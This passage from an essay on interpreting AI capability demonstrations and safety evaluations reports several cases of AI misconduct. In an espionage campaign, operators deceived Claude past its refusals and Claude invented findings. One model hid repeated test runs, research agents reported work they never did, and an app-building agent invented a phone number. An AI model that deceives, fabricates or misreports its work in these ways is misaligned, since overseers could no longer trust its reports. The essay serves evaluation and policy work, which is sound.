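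A rerun should change only one thing, whereas AlphaStar's live match changed both the camera and the training time. Few outsiders will spend $20,000 to repeat the C compiler project. When a rerun is too expensive, reporting a range, such as 0.46 to 0.78, is more honest than reporting a single figure.

### The shadow evaluations

A test from the summer of 2026 is good practice for all three steps because its designers recorded many of the conditions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues describe what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's attempt as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

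They did this with two papers, one on describing and controlling the personalities of chatbots and the other on detecting when the data fed to a model that works on tables has drifted from what the model was built for. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days, $3,000 of model usage, paid GPUs and web access.

The agents did the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in OpenClaw that the researchers patched. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the graders' own early ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI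 reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The narrow claim is that in mid-2026 this model, in this scaffold, could do the engineering of AI research but could not write an acceptable paper on either of two open questions. Two failures are weak evidence by themselves, since a system with a 30% chance of acceptance on each paper would fail both times about half the time. The low scores and the graders' reasons are more informative. One grader called it "proof by example" when the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

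Three interventions during the runs helped the agents, so they can't explain the failures. The researchers patched a bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite. Only conditions that held the agents back could justify discounting the failures.

| What may have held the agents back | Evidence about how much it mattered |
|---|---|
| The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in one run and 5 in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory | The researchers saw no difference in quality, though the run with 14 restarts got the lower score |
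| The scaffold may not have suited the model | One of the two papers, rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its maker's own scaffold, showed nearly all the same failures |
| Six days is much less than the graders had spent | The agents stopped with time and money left |
| The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred approach | The agents' own AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms, but it never accepted a draft, so it may reject everything |
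| The agents had to produce a paper and could not give up | Untested; it may have encouraged them to write up negative results |
| A stronger model existed, but Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in this kind of research | Untested |

The rerun is the best evidence in the table. In it, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. A badly chosen scaffold is therefore an unlikely explanation for the failures. However, the rerun covered only one paper, and the researchers put less work into the second scaffold than the first.

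The runs also show how unreliable guesses are. Before sharing any results, the researchers surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the logs contained no sign that they had misrepresented experiments to get a better conclusion. Ten of twelve correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts.

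That honesty may not extend to other tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which behaved well in the shadow rerun, hid its repeated runs in Owen and Bye's experiment, possibly because they asked for a higher score, while the task in the shadow evaluations was to produce a paper.

These results are compatible with AI speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase. Both findings can be right because agents are good at work that a program can score, and much of the work of improving AI is of that kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier progress depends on open-ended work.

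### How long do restrictions last?

A reader who has discounted a result because of a restriction will want to know how soon the restriction might disappear. The table gives dates for the game-playing and olympiad systems.

| System and restriction | In force from | Ended | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five: no wards, no Roshan | June 2018 | July 2018 | Beat strong players in August |
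| OpenAI Five: extra couriers that could not die | June 2018 | August 2018 | Lost twice at The International, then won twelve recorded games in a row |
| OpenAI Five: small hero pool | June 2018 | Never; 17 of 117 heroes in April 2019 | In training with up to 25 heroes, reached about the 95th percentile of players |
| AlphaStar: view of the whole map | December 2018 | January 2019 | Lost at first; Grandmaster by October 2019 |
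| AlphaStar: one race only | December 2018 | By October 2019 | Grandmaster with all three races |
| Olympiad systems: experts translated the problems | July 2024 | July 2025 | 35 points, up from 28 |
| Olympiad systems: days of computing | July 2024 | July 2025 | The same 35 points, within the contest's time limit |

Most of these restrictions ended within a year, but these three cases can't show that restrictions generally do. They are included because they are famous and well documented, and projects become famous partly by overcoming their early limits. Nobody keeps a list of the demonstrations whose developers moved on without lifting the restrictions.

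The dates also measure different things. OpenAI dropped its restrictions from one program that it kept training, while the olympiad restrictions ended because a general language model, a different kind of system, replaced AlphaProof. AlphaStar's view of the whole map lasted a month if counted until DeepMind changed the rule, but most of a year if counted until the program played well without it. OpenAI's "never" means only that the public matches ended before the pool grew, and more training might have enlarged it.

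OpenAI Five's hero pool shows the risk of extrapolating from how quickly a restriction has been loosened. The pool grew from five heroes to 18 between June and July 2018. At that rate it would have included all 117 by about March 2019, but in April the program was playing with 17. Adding the missing parts of the game had been quick, while each new hero interacted with all the others. The reason for a restriction is therefore a better guide than its age to how long it will last. A restriction that exists because nobody has built a feature yet may be lifted within weeks, and one that keeps the number of combinations manageable may last much longer, though a single program is weak evidence for this.

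### Who is moving the goalposts?

Developers complain that critics find a new caveat after every success. *El Efecto IA y las dificultades del progreso tecnológico*, a post by Alvy on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, describes the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The olympiad systems can look like an example, because by 2025 the two main objections to the 2024 result no longer applied and critics had new ones.

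AI announcements repeatedly claim more than the evidence supports. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) writes as a speech recognition veteran who helped promise in the 1990s that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. The field repeated that promise for decades, and fulfilling it took nearly thirty more years and an entirely different technology. Pieraccini accepts that today's AI is powerful and improving every month.

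Gebru and Bender go further in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article on the AI news of summer 2026 in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that the hacking incidents were failures of ordinary security and that the mathematical results were less novel than they seemed. The second argument is hard to extend to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November.

METR's best-known chart rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from that chart with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the work their staff give to AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a good argument against using a chart of tidy tasks to forecast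 performance on messy ones, but it doesn't show that any particular demonstration was false.

The two sides often judge a result by different standards from the start. Kapoor and colleagues describe how reactions to Anthropic's C compiler split. Enthusiasts compared it with what agents could do before and saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both were right, and neither side had changed its standard. Anthropic could have prevented much of the disagreement by stating beforehand which comparison it intended.

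A fair caveat applies to the claim as the developer announced it. "Only 17 heroes" is a fair objection to "beat the world champions at Dota 2", but "it doesn't understand what a hero is" is not, because nobody claimed that it did. A caveat is more persuasive if the critic raised it before the result, although late caveats can be correct. For example, it is fair to object that the agent that published an iPhone app invented a phone number, even though nobody thought to ask about that beforehand.

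It also helps to record what happens to a result when a condition is removed. The olympiad systems scored higher when the problems no longer had to be translated, which counts against anyone who thought they depended on the translation. Those who thought OpenAI Five depended on its small hero pool were still right when the project ended. A critic whose caveats repeatedly turn out not to matter in a field deserves less attention there the next time. It makes sense to keep the same record for developers, since they also change their criteria. Presto, for example, counted an order typed by a worker in Manila as an order without intervention.

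### Fixing the conditions in advance

The usual remedy is for both sides to agree on the conditions before the run, so that neither can adjust them to suit the result. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) shows how this can work even for research, which has no answer key. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work, along with conditions that an acceptable paper on it would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

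Because the scientists set the conditions beforehand, nobody can accuse them of inventing an objection to each paper. Critics would also have to accept the result if an agent did meet the conditions. But the conditions were necessary, not sufficient, so a paper could meet all of them and still be dull, and meeting them wouldn't prove that the agent did good science.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that if a task is specified precisely enough to grade automatically, developers can also train a model for it. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the rules and keeping the questions private, as Welleck and the shadow evaluators did by using unpublished research. But private questions don't stay private for long. Owen and Bye designed their test around a paper that the models had not been trained on, and before they finished writing up the test, new models came out that seemed to have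 been trained on that paper.

Rigid rules can also produce a worse test. The shadow evaluators set a 120-hour deadline. By then, the agents had handed in papers that the agents' own reviews rated as weak rejections, along with plans for further experiments. The researchers gave them another day because they were looking for an upper bound. If they had refused, critics could reasonably have said that the agents ran out of time. Fixing the conditions should therefore mean writing down the plan and reporting every departure from it, with the reason.

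Even a written plan leaves many choices to the people who run the test, including which questions to ask and how to read the logs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Kirgis and colleagues state it more specifically, saying that some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is not imminent. The team's result fits that view. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the disagreements, and for future tests they want "adversarial collaborators" in the core team.

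An opponent who helped choose the questions and the scaffold would find it much harder to dismiss the result. Similarly, if a sceptic agrees before a company's demonstration that a particular run would change their mind, they can't easily add a new condition when it succeeds, and the company can't easily claim more than the run was designed to show.

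## Using demonstrations in safety assessments and policy

How much to discount a demonstration for human help also depends on what the reader has to decide. The help makes the result weaker evidence about what the AI would do without it, but there is little reason to discount the result if people would be helping anyway.

How much to discount a demonstration for human help depends on the risk being assessed. In GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker, a researcher clicked and typed for the model. A bank assessing fraud risk should hardly discount the result, because a fraudster would do the same. Someone assessing whether the model could escape supervision and hire its own helpers should discount nearly all of it, because the researchers supplied the plan and did the clicking and typing.

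| Decision | What the reader needs to know | How to treat human help | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Can a person with bad intentions succeed using this system? | Hardly discount it, if attackers could supply the same help | The hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which people approved the major steps |
| Preventing loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible and they can't stop it | Can the system succeed with nobody on its side? | Discount heavily | The TaskRabbit test |
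| Judging whether AI can automate AI research | Can the system run a project by itself? | Discount heavily, unless the claim is only that AI speeds researchers up | The C compiler, for which an expert rebuilt the tests when the agents got stuck |
| Forecasting economic effects | Does it succeed often and cheaply enough to be worth using? | Count it as a cost | OpenAI's agents, which finish 46% of certain research tasks alone |

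The economic figure comes from OpenAI's own data, which Udinmwen (2026) covered in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The tasks would take a person two to four hours. The same agents failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category. The heaviest users among the researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks saves an employer less than 46% of the work, because staff must check every result to find the failures. Suppose a company gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and that checking a result takes one hour. The staff spend 100 hours checking and 162 hours redoing the 54 failures, which saves 38 of the original 300 hours before the company pays for any computing. If a check takes ten minutes, the saving rises to about 40%. The time spent checking therefore matters as much as the success rate,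 and a demonstration rarely includes it. Kapoor and colleagues add that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average scores, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the best runs will expect adoption too early.

### The false all-clear

A *false all-clear* happens when testers find no dangerous ability in a system that has one. A successful test proves that the ability exists under some conditions, but a failed test proves only that the system did not succeed with those tools, that budget and that many tries. Testers handicap the system when they allow only one attempt, leave out tools an attacker would use, or test a model that refuses to take part, and readers cannot detect this from the score.

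In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help, using methods such as repeated tries and better prompts. With eight hours on a single high-end processor, they raised its score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to the starting point. A safety team that tested only the original agent would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it after those eight hours.

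*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) tested seven models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps, and varied only the token budget. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no extra skill needed from the operator. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the test did not find the upper bound. Newer models also did better at the same budget. At 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, while one from February 2026 completed 9.8.

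Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound this way. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. That judgement is useful, but it relied on trends and information from Anthropic as well as on the tests, so readers should give it less weight than a measured upper bound.

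Testers can match the effort they put into a test to the attacker they are concerned about. Developers could otherwise object that no model can ever be cleared, since a critic can always blame a failure on too little effort. A test meant to rule out misuse by a lone amateur needs an amateur's budget and tools, and one meant to rule out misuse by a government needs far more. Testers can then publish scores at several budgets. If the scores stop rising well before the chosen limit, the test convincingly rules out that misuse. If they are still rising at the limit, the test shows little beyond what the model can do with that budget.

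Kapoor and colleagues point out that safety testing by outsiders can break a company's terms of service, and they ask developers to give these testers early access and legal protection. An independent team that has to stop at the model's first refusal may write a more reassuring report than the company's own staff, who can turn refusals off.

### The hacking campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack that the company detected that September. It reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and believed this was the first documented large-scale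 cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the targets' systems, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic derived the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Work done outside Claude is much harder to detect from those requests. The attackers had built a system for coordinating many copies of the model and had chosen 30 organisations to spy on. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything it reported. If they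 did some of this checking outside Claude, the figure is too high.

An assessment can also underestimate what a model can do without human help. A spy agency has good reason to want a person to approve each escalation even if the software doesn't need one, because a clumsy intrusion could cause a diplomatic incident. The approvals show how the group chose to work, and are only weak evidence that Claude would have got stuck without them.

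None of this matters much to a reader concerned with misuse, because the attackers supplied the approvals and checking, and future attackers will too. A success rate of a handful in 30 is not reassuring either, since a spy needs only a few successes. Anthropic's further claim that less experienced groups can now potentially mount attacks of this kind deserves a larger discount, because this group was well funded and professionally organised, and nobody has shown from this case how much of the result depended on that.

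The campaign is weak evidence about loss of control, because the operators had to persuade Claude that it was doing legitimate defensive work. The campaign therefore does not show that the model would attack someone of its own accord. It is still a warning to safety testers, because the deception overcame Claude's refusals. A tester who saw the model refuse and recorded that it could not carry out such an attack would have been wrong.

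Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that defenders use to look for the same attackers in their own networks. The 13-page report also contains no victims' names and no logs. The complaint was reasonable, but indicators would mainly have helped to confirm that the campaign took place and to protect other targets, not to test the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Testing that claim requires someone outside the company to read the record of what the operators typed and what Claude did.

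Anthropic had reason to withhold that record, since publishing it could expose the victims and help imitators. It also had conflicting interests, because the report made its model look powerful and its safeguards look weak. A confidential review is the obvious compromise, like the one METR did a year later of Anthropic's AI research.

### Claude's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August, on a scale developed by Epoch AI, and collaborated with people on more than 90%. Anthropic found no part of the work that Claude did fully autonomously. The share Claude led had grown from 1% in March, according to Reuters in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, or from below 1% in February, according to other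 accounts.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and they may share blind spots with the models they rate. They can also judge only what somebody wrote down. If a researcher had the decisive idea over lunch and then typed a short instruction, the record would show Claude doing nearly everything. Anthropic could check for this by having researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

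A steady bias in the ratings would distort the 26% more than the growth. If the raters always overrated Claude by the same amount, the share would still have grown. The growth is therefore better evidence than the 26%, provided that the same model did all the rating and staff did not change how they recorded their work.

Asking staff is not clearly better. Anthropic had used an internal survey in its case that the risk from automated research was low. When METR (2026) reviewed that case in May, it found that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still be poor judges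 of their own speed.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going, because it is a share of tasks and some tasks matter more than others. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier measures speed more directly, though it covers only well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026, Anthropic said that its research was significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it (Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*). The two statements are compatible because METR compared one year with the next, while Anthropic compared its current pace with what it would be without AI.

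Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain from AI about ten times the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. Its author thinks a fortyfold gain, ten times the fourfold one, would much more than double the pace, and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If that is right, a company using Anthropic's conversion could pass a danger point while its calculations still showed a wide margin.

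For loss of control, some less quoted numbers from the same announcement are more useful. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions. A blocked action isn't necessarily dangerous. No staff could read a billion decisions, so "under human supervision" must mostly mean supervision by software that people designed. Assessors need to know how often that software misses something, which they can't work out from the number of blocked actions.

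### How company frameworks count human help

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks listing the capabilities that would require them to add protections. The wording of each threshold determines whether a result achieved with human help counts, and the same framework can count such results under one threshold and exclude them under another. Companies revise these frameworks often, so readers should check the current version before relying on older wording.

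OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful assistance to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". This threshold describes success with a person's help, so such a result needs no discount. For hacking, one route to the more serious "Critical" level was a model that could find and exploit flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". On a strict reading, the 2025 espionage campaign would not have met this criterion because of the operators' approvals, although those approvals would have made no noticeable difference to the victims.

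OpenAI's High threshold for AI that improves AI was a model as useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", which implies a human working with the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. This meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Because the claim assumes human direction, a demonstration with a supervisor present is a fair test of it. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher, and a demonstration of that would require much closer attention to what the supervisor contributed.

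Google DeepMind's 2025 framework separated the two ideas. One threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI development, and another concerned AI that could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" at Google working on AI algorithms, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The cost condition is unusual and makes the threshold harder to reach, since a system that matched a team at fifty times the price would not count. This condition makes sense for forecasting what will spread through the economy, but less sense for an early warning, because the price of a given ability has tended to fall.

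Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic likewise asked whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". By August 2026 the company was also asking whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, a test that a model could meet without ever working alone. This matters because a large group of researchers with excellent tools can speed up progress dangerously even if a person is involved in every task. Evidence of human help is therefore reassuring when the threshold is full automation, but irrelevant when it is acceleration.

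The threshold's wording also lets people interpret the same facts differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a company and its reviewer can interpret a threshold differently with access to the same internal data, it gives an early warning only if somebody decides in advance what to do in unclear cases.

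OpenAI's 2025 text was more precise about the risk of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. In it, the company committed to approximating what an adversary could extract, using a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the "best presently-available scaffolds". That is the right standard for a misuse threshold. Readers of a company's safety report can check whether the tests met it by looking for the budget, the number of tries and the version of the model.

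### Acting early or waiting

Policymakers have to decide which kind of result should trigger action. Some people would act on upper-bound demonstrations, including assisted ones, because they give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues note that a new ability takes a while to spread after its first demonstration, and a government that waits until many people can use it cheaply and without help has used up that time.

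The hacking reports give this some support. In June 2025 Anthropic identified attackers who used Claude but directed the operations themselves. In September it detected the espionage campaign, in which people spent minutes supervising work that took Claude hours. Three months is very little time to write a regulation. But both accounts come from one company and describe different attackers, so the change may reflect which attackers were caught as much as what AI could do.

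The argument for acting early is stronger for automated AI research, because the signs may be ambiguous until late. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult to detect or rule out the most extreme scenarios in advance. It also finds that the existing evidence, most of which companies release voluntarily, is insufficient for forecasting.

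The other camp would wait for reliable performance without help. Its members point to the harm false alarms can do. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The most famous sample, a news story about unicorns, was the best of ten tries, as OpenAI stated next to it. The company released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay harmed few people, but a law written that February would have targeted a danger that had not appeared, and might have been slow to repeal. False alarms also make later warnings less credible.

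Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes this side on self-improving AI. He named four conditions for a lasting cycle in which models build better successors: lower computing needs, faster training, stronger capabilities, and gains that continue in later generations. "Zero of those four have been met," he said in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). He invests in AI companies and would bear some of the cost of early regulation. The fourth condition is also a poor trigger for a precaution, because the cycle would already be under way by the time anyone could confirm it.

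Whether a disagreement about hidden human help matters depends on the action being considered, though each camp tends to argue as if there were only one kind. Suppose a harm would cost society 20 units if a system has a certain ability, and a precaution that would prevent it costs one unit. The precaution is worth taking if the chance that the system has the ability is above 5%. Two people who disagree about hidden help, and so put that chance at 46% and 78%, should both take it. If the precaution costs 12 units, the break-even point is 60%, and only the person with the higher estimate should take it.

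Measures that take few resources and can be reversed can follow an assisted demonstration almost at once. For example, four weeks before they told the public, Kapoor and colleagues told Apple that their agent had published an app, which gave the company time to prepare for automated spam. Measures that take many resources or are permanent need better evidence, and an unassisted rerun is usually the easiest way to get it.

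Limits can also be based on a measure that doesn't depend on demonstrations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

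Loss avoids arguments about hidden help because it doesn't involve helpers, lucky tries or refusals. But it doesn't reflect scaffolds or the later training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ widely in what they can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

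The two camps disagree partly about facts. If unassisted versions usually follow assisted demonstrations within months, and the relevant precautions take years, acting early is right even if it causes some false alarms. Waiting is right if the gap is usually long, if the help in the demonstrations came from experts whom few attackers could hire, or if reliability stalls while the best runs keep improving. A list of past upper-bound demonstrations, with the date on which an ordinary user could first do the same thing without help, would help settle the disagreement. The list would have to include demonstrations that were never repeated without help, so someone would have to start it before knowing which those were.

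## Writing a disclosure that others can use

Anyone who announces an AI result can save readers much of this investigation, because the important facts are easy to write down during a project and hard to recover a year later. Kapoor and colleagues give six recommendations for people who run long, real-world trials. Each, if followed, would have changed what the public understood about at least one well-known case.

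### Six recommendations and what they would have changed

Testers should first state which ability a trial measures and what a success would show. For its 2023 Gemini video, Google could have written "Gemini recognises a game from three photographs and a hint", which was true and would not have led viewers to think they were watching a live conversation.

Testers should also record when, why and how people step in. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker should have included a line saying that a researcher had at one point replaced the model's reasoning. Records of robot tests should also separate the kinds of human work involved. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act in the physical world, distinguishes between resetting a scene, labelling data, correcting mistakes and watching for danger.

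The third recommendation is to analyse and publish the logs. If IBM had done so during the 1997 match, Kasparov's accusation might have lasted days instead of years.

The fourth recommendation is to monitor the run live. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude ran a shop in Anthropic's office and made substantial losses, partly by giving excessive discounts. A monitor could have flagged the first sale below cost. But stopping the agent there would have hidden how badly it did when left alone, so testers should decide beforehand which alarms justify intervening and which they will only record.

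A dry run exposes faults in the scaffold and in the testers' assumptions before the real run. Trying the published instructions once on a clean machine would probably have revealed the "hello world" failure in Anthropic's C compiler. Dry runs also let developers tune the system, as Tesla's practice drives did, so they belong in the disclosure too.

Lastly, testers should report cost next to the result, ideally at several budgets. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave the computing cost of its 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, so readers could not tell who else could afford such a result. They could not have estimated it from the difficulty of the problems either, since reported costs among the efforts that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ran from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to task difficulty.

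The six recommendations include no separate item for the number of attempts or for who chose which attempt to show. This omission matters little for a trial that costs $1,000 and happens once, but a great deal for an olympiad score or a robot video, where a team can try again without reporting it.

### What other standards add

Soon after the Dota 2 and StarCraft matches, the games researchers Volz and Naujoks (2020) complained in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* that such milestones produce few interpretable results. They proposed that researchers describe the problem, the solution and the measurement. The problem includes how the program receives the game state and any limit on its reaction time. The solution includes the computing it used and what they call human knowledge engineering, down to constants that experts chose. The measurement includes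 the number of trials and the kind of opponent.

An announcement of OpenAI Five's win that followed these guidelines would have reported the hand-written purchase rules beside the score. But Volz and Naujoks meant the guidelines as a starting point and had not yet tried them on real experiments. The guidelines also don't cover human help during a run, which has become the most contentious item now that agents work for days.

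*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is the most detailed standard for tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It covers only sets of questions about chemical and biological weapons. Developers who follow it state the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, how human experts scored, and what result would have proved their conclusion wrong.

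In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped develop STREAM, applied the standard to the safety reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave some or all of the required information. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and the reports were among the most detailed of the time.

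One case shows how an innocent choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The test was multiple choice, with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers looking for warning signs would have found none in the first pair of scores. OpenAI had stated its format, so its report lacked only a sentence on how that choice might affect the score.

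*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, proposes reporting separately what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what it completed within the rules and what someone outside verified. Saying only that the breathing app from the iPhone test "was published" omits these distinctions. The app was technically complete, and Apple's approval was a sort of outside verification, but the invented phone number makes it hard to say that the agent kept to the rules.

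Researchers who use AI in their own work have the opposite problem of disclosing how much the AI did. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work and people checked it loosely. Readers of AI demonstrations instead need to hear most about the tasks people did.

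Mohapatra and Pruthi also examined 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. Of those from ICLR, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% synthetic data, though part of that gap must exist because people rarely use AI to make data. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements did so. The respondents volunteered and probably cared about disclosure already, so researchers in general may expect less.

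Ninety-five unrelated ICLR papers carried the same statement, word for word, which matters to anyone designing a disclosure form. General sentences are easier to copy from one project to another than names, numbers and dates.

### A one-page form

The form below combines these proposals. It has one line for the claim and ten for the conditions, including those that held the system back as well as those that helped it. "Unknown" and "withheld" are acceptable entries, but no line should be left empty. The middle column describes the iPhone app test. The right-hand column is filled in from Cursor's January 2026 announcement of its browser, with "blank" for what the announcement left out.

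| Line | iPhone app test | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, with its main condition | An agent built a simple iPhone app and got it through Apple's review, with one avoidable hint | Hundreds of agents built a browser from scratch in about a week |
| Version and availability | Claude Opus 4.6, a public model; the app is in the App Store | GPT-5.2; the browser's code was public, but build instructions were blank |
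| Rule differences | Apple's normal rules; people set up the accounts, and the agent knew it was under test | Blank on which outside software "from scratch" allowed |
| Tuning | Two dry runs, with repairs to the scaffold afterwards | Partly filled: the team reorganised the agents after an early arrangement failed; Lin's follow-up gave more |
| Scaffold | OpenClaw with default settings, except for the prompts, wider access to the virtual Mac, a helper agent that checked outputs, and checks every five minutes | Filled: agents working in a hierarchy |
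| Attempts | One full run | Blank on earlier or abandoned runs |
| Interventions | Five: two for Apple's security prompts, one restart, one release approval, one hint about login details | Blank; Lin later said that people could stop the run but not steer it |
| Selection | The team reported its only full run, and chose an easy app on purpose | Blank on how the team chose the version it showed |
| Grader | Apple decided on publication; the team judged the logs and classified the interventions | Blank; the chief executive posted that the browser "kind of works" |
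| Cost | About $1,000, plus $50 and eight hours of work for the setup | Blank in dollars; Kapoor and colleagues list about 3 billion tokens, or $10,000 to $50,000 |
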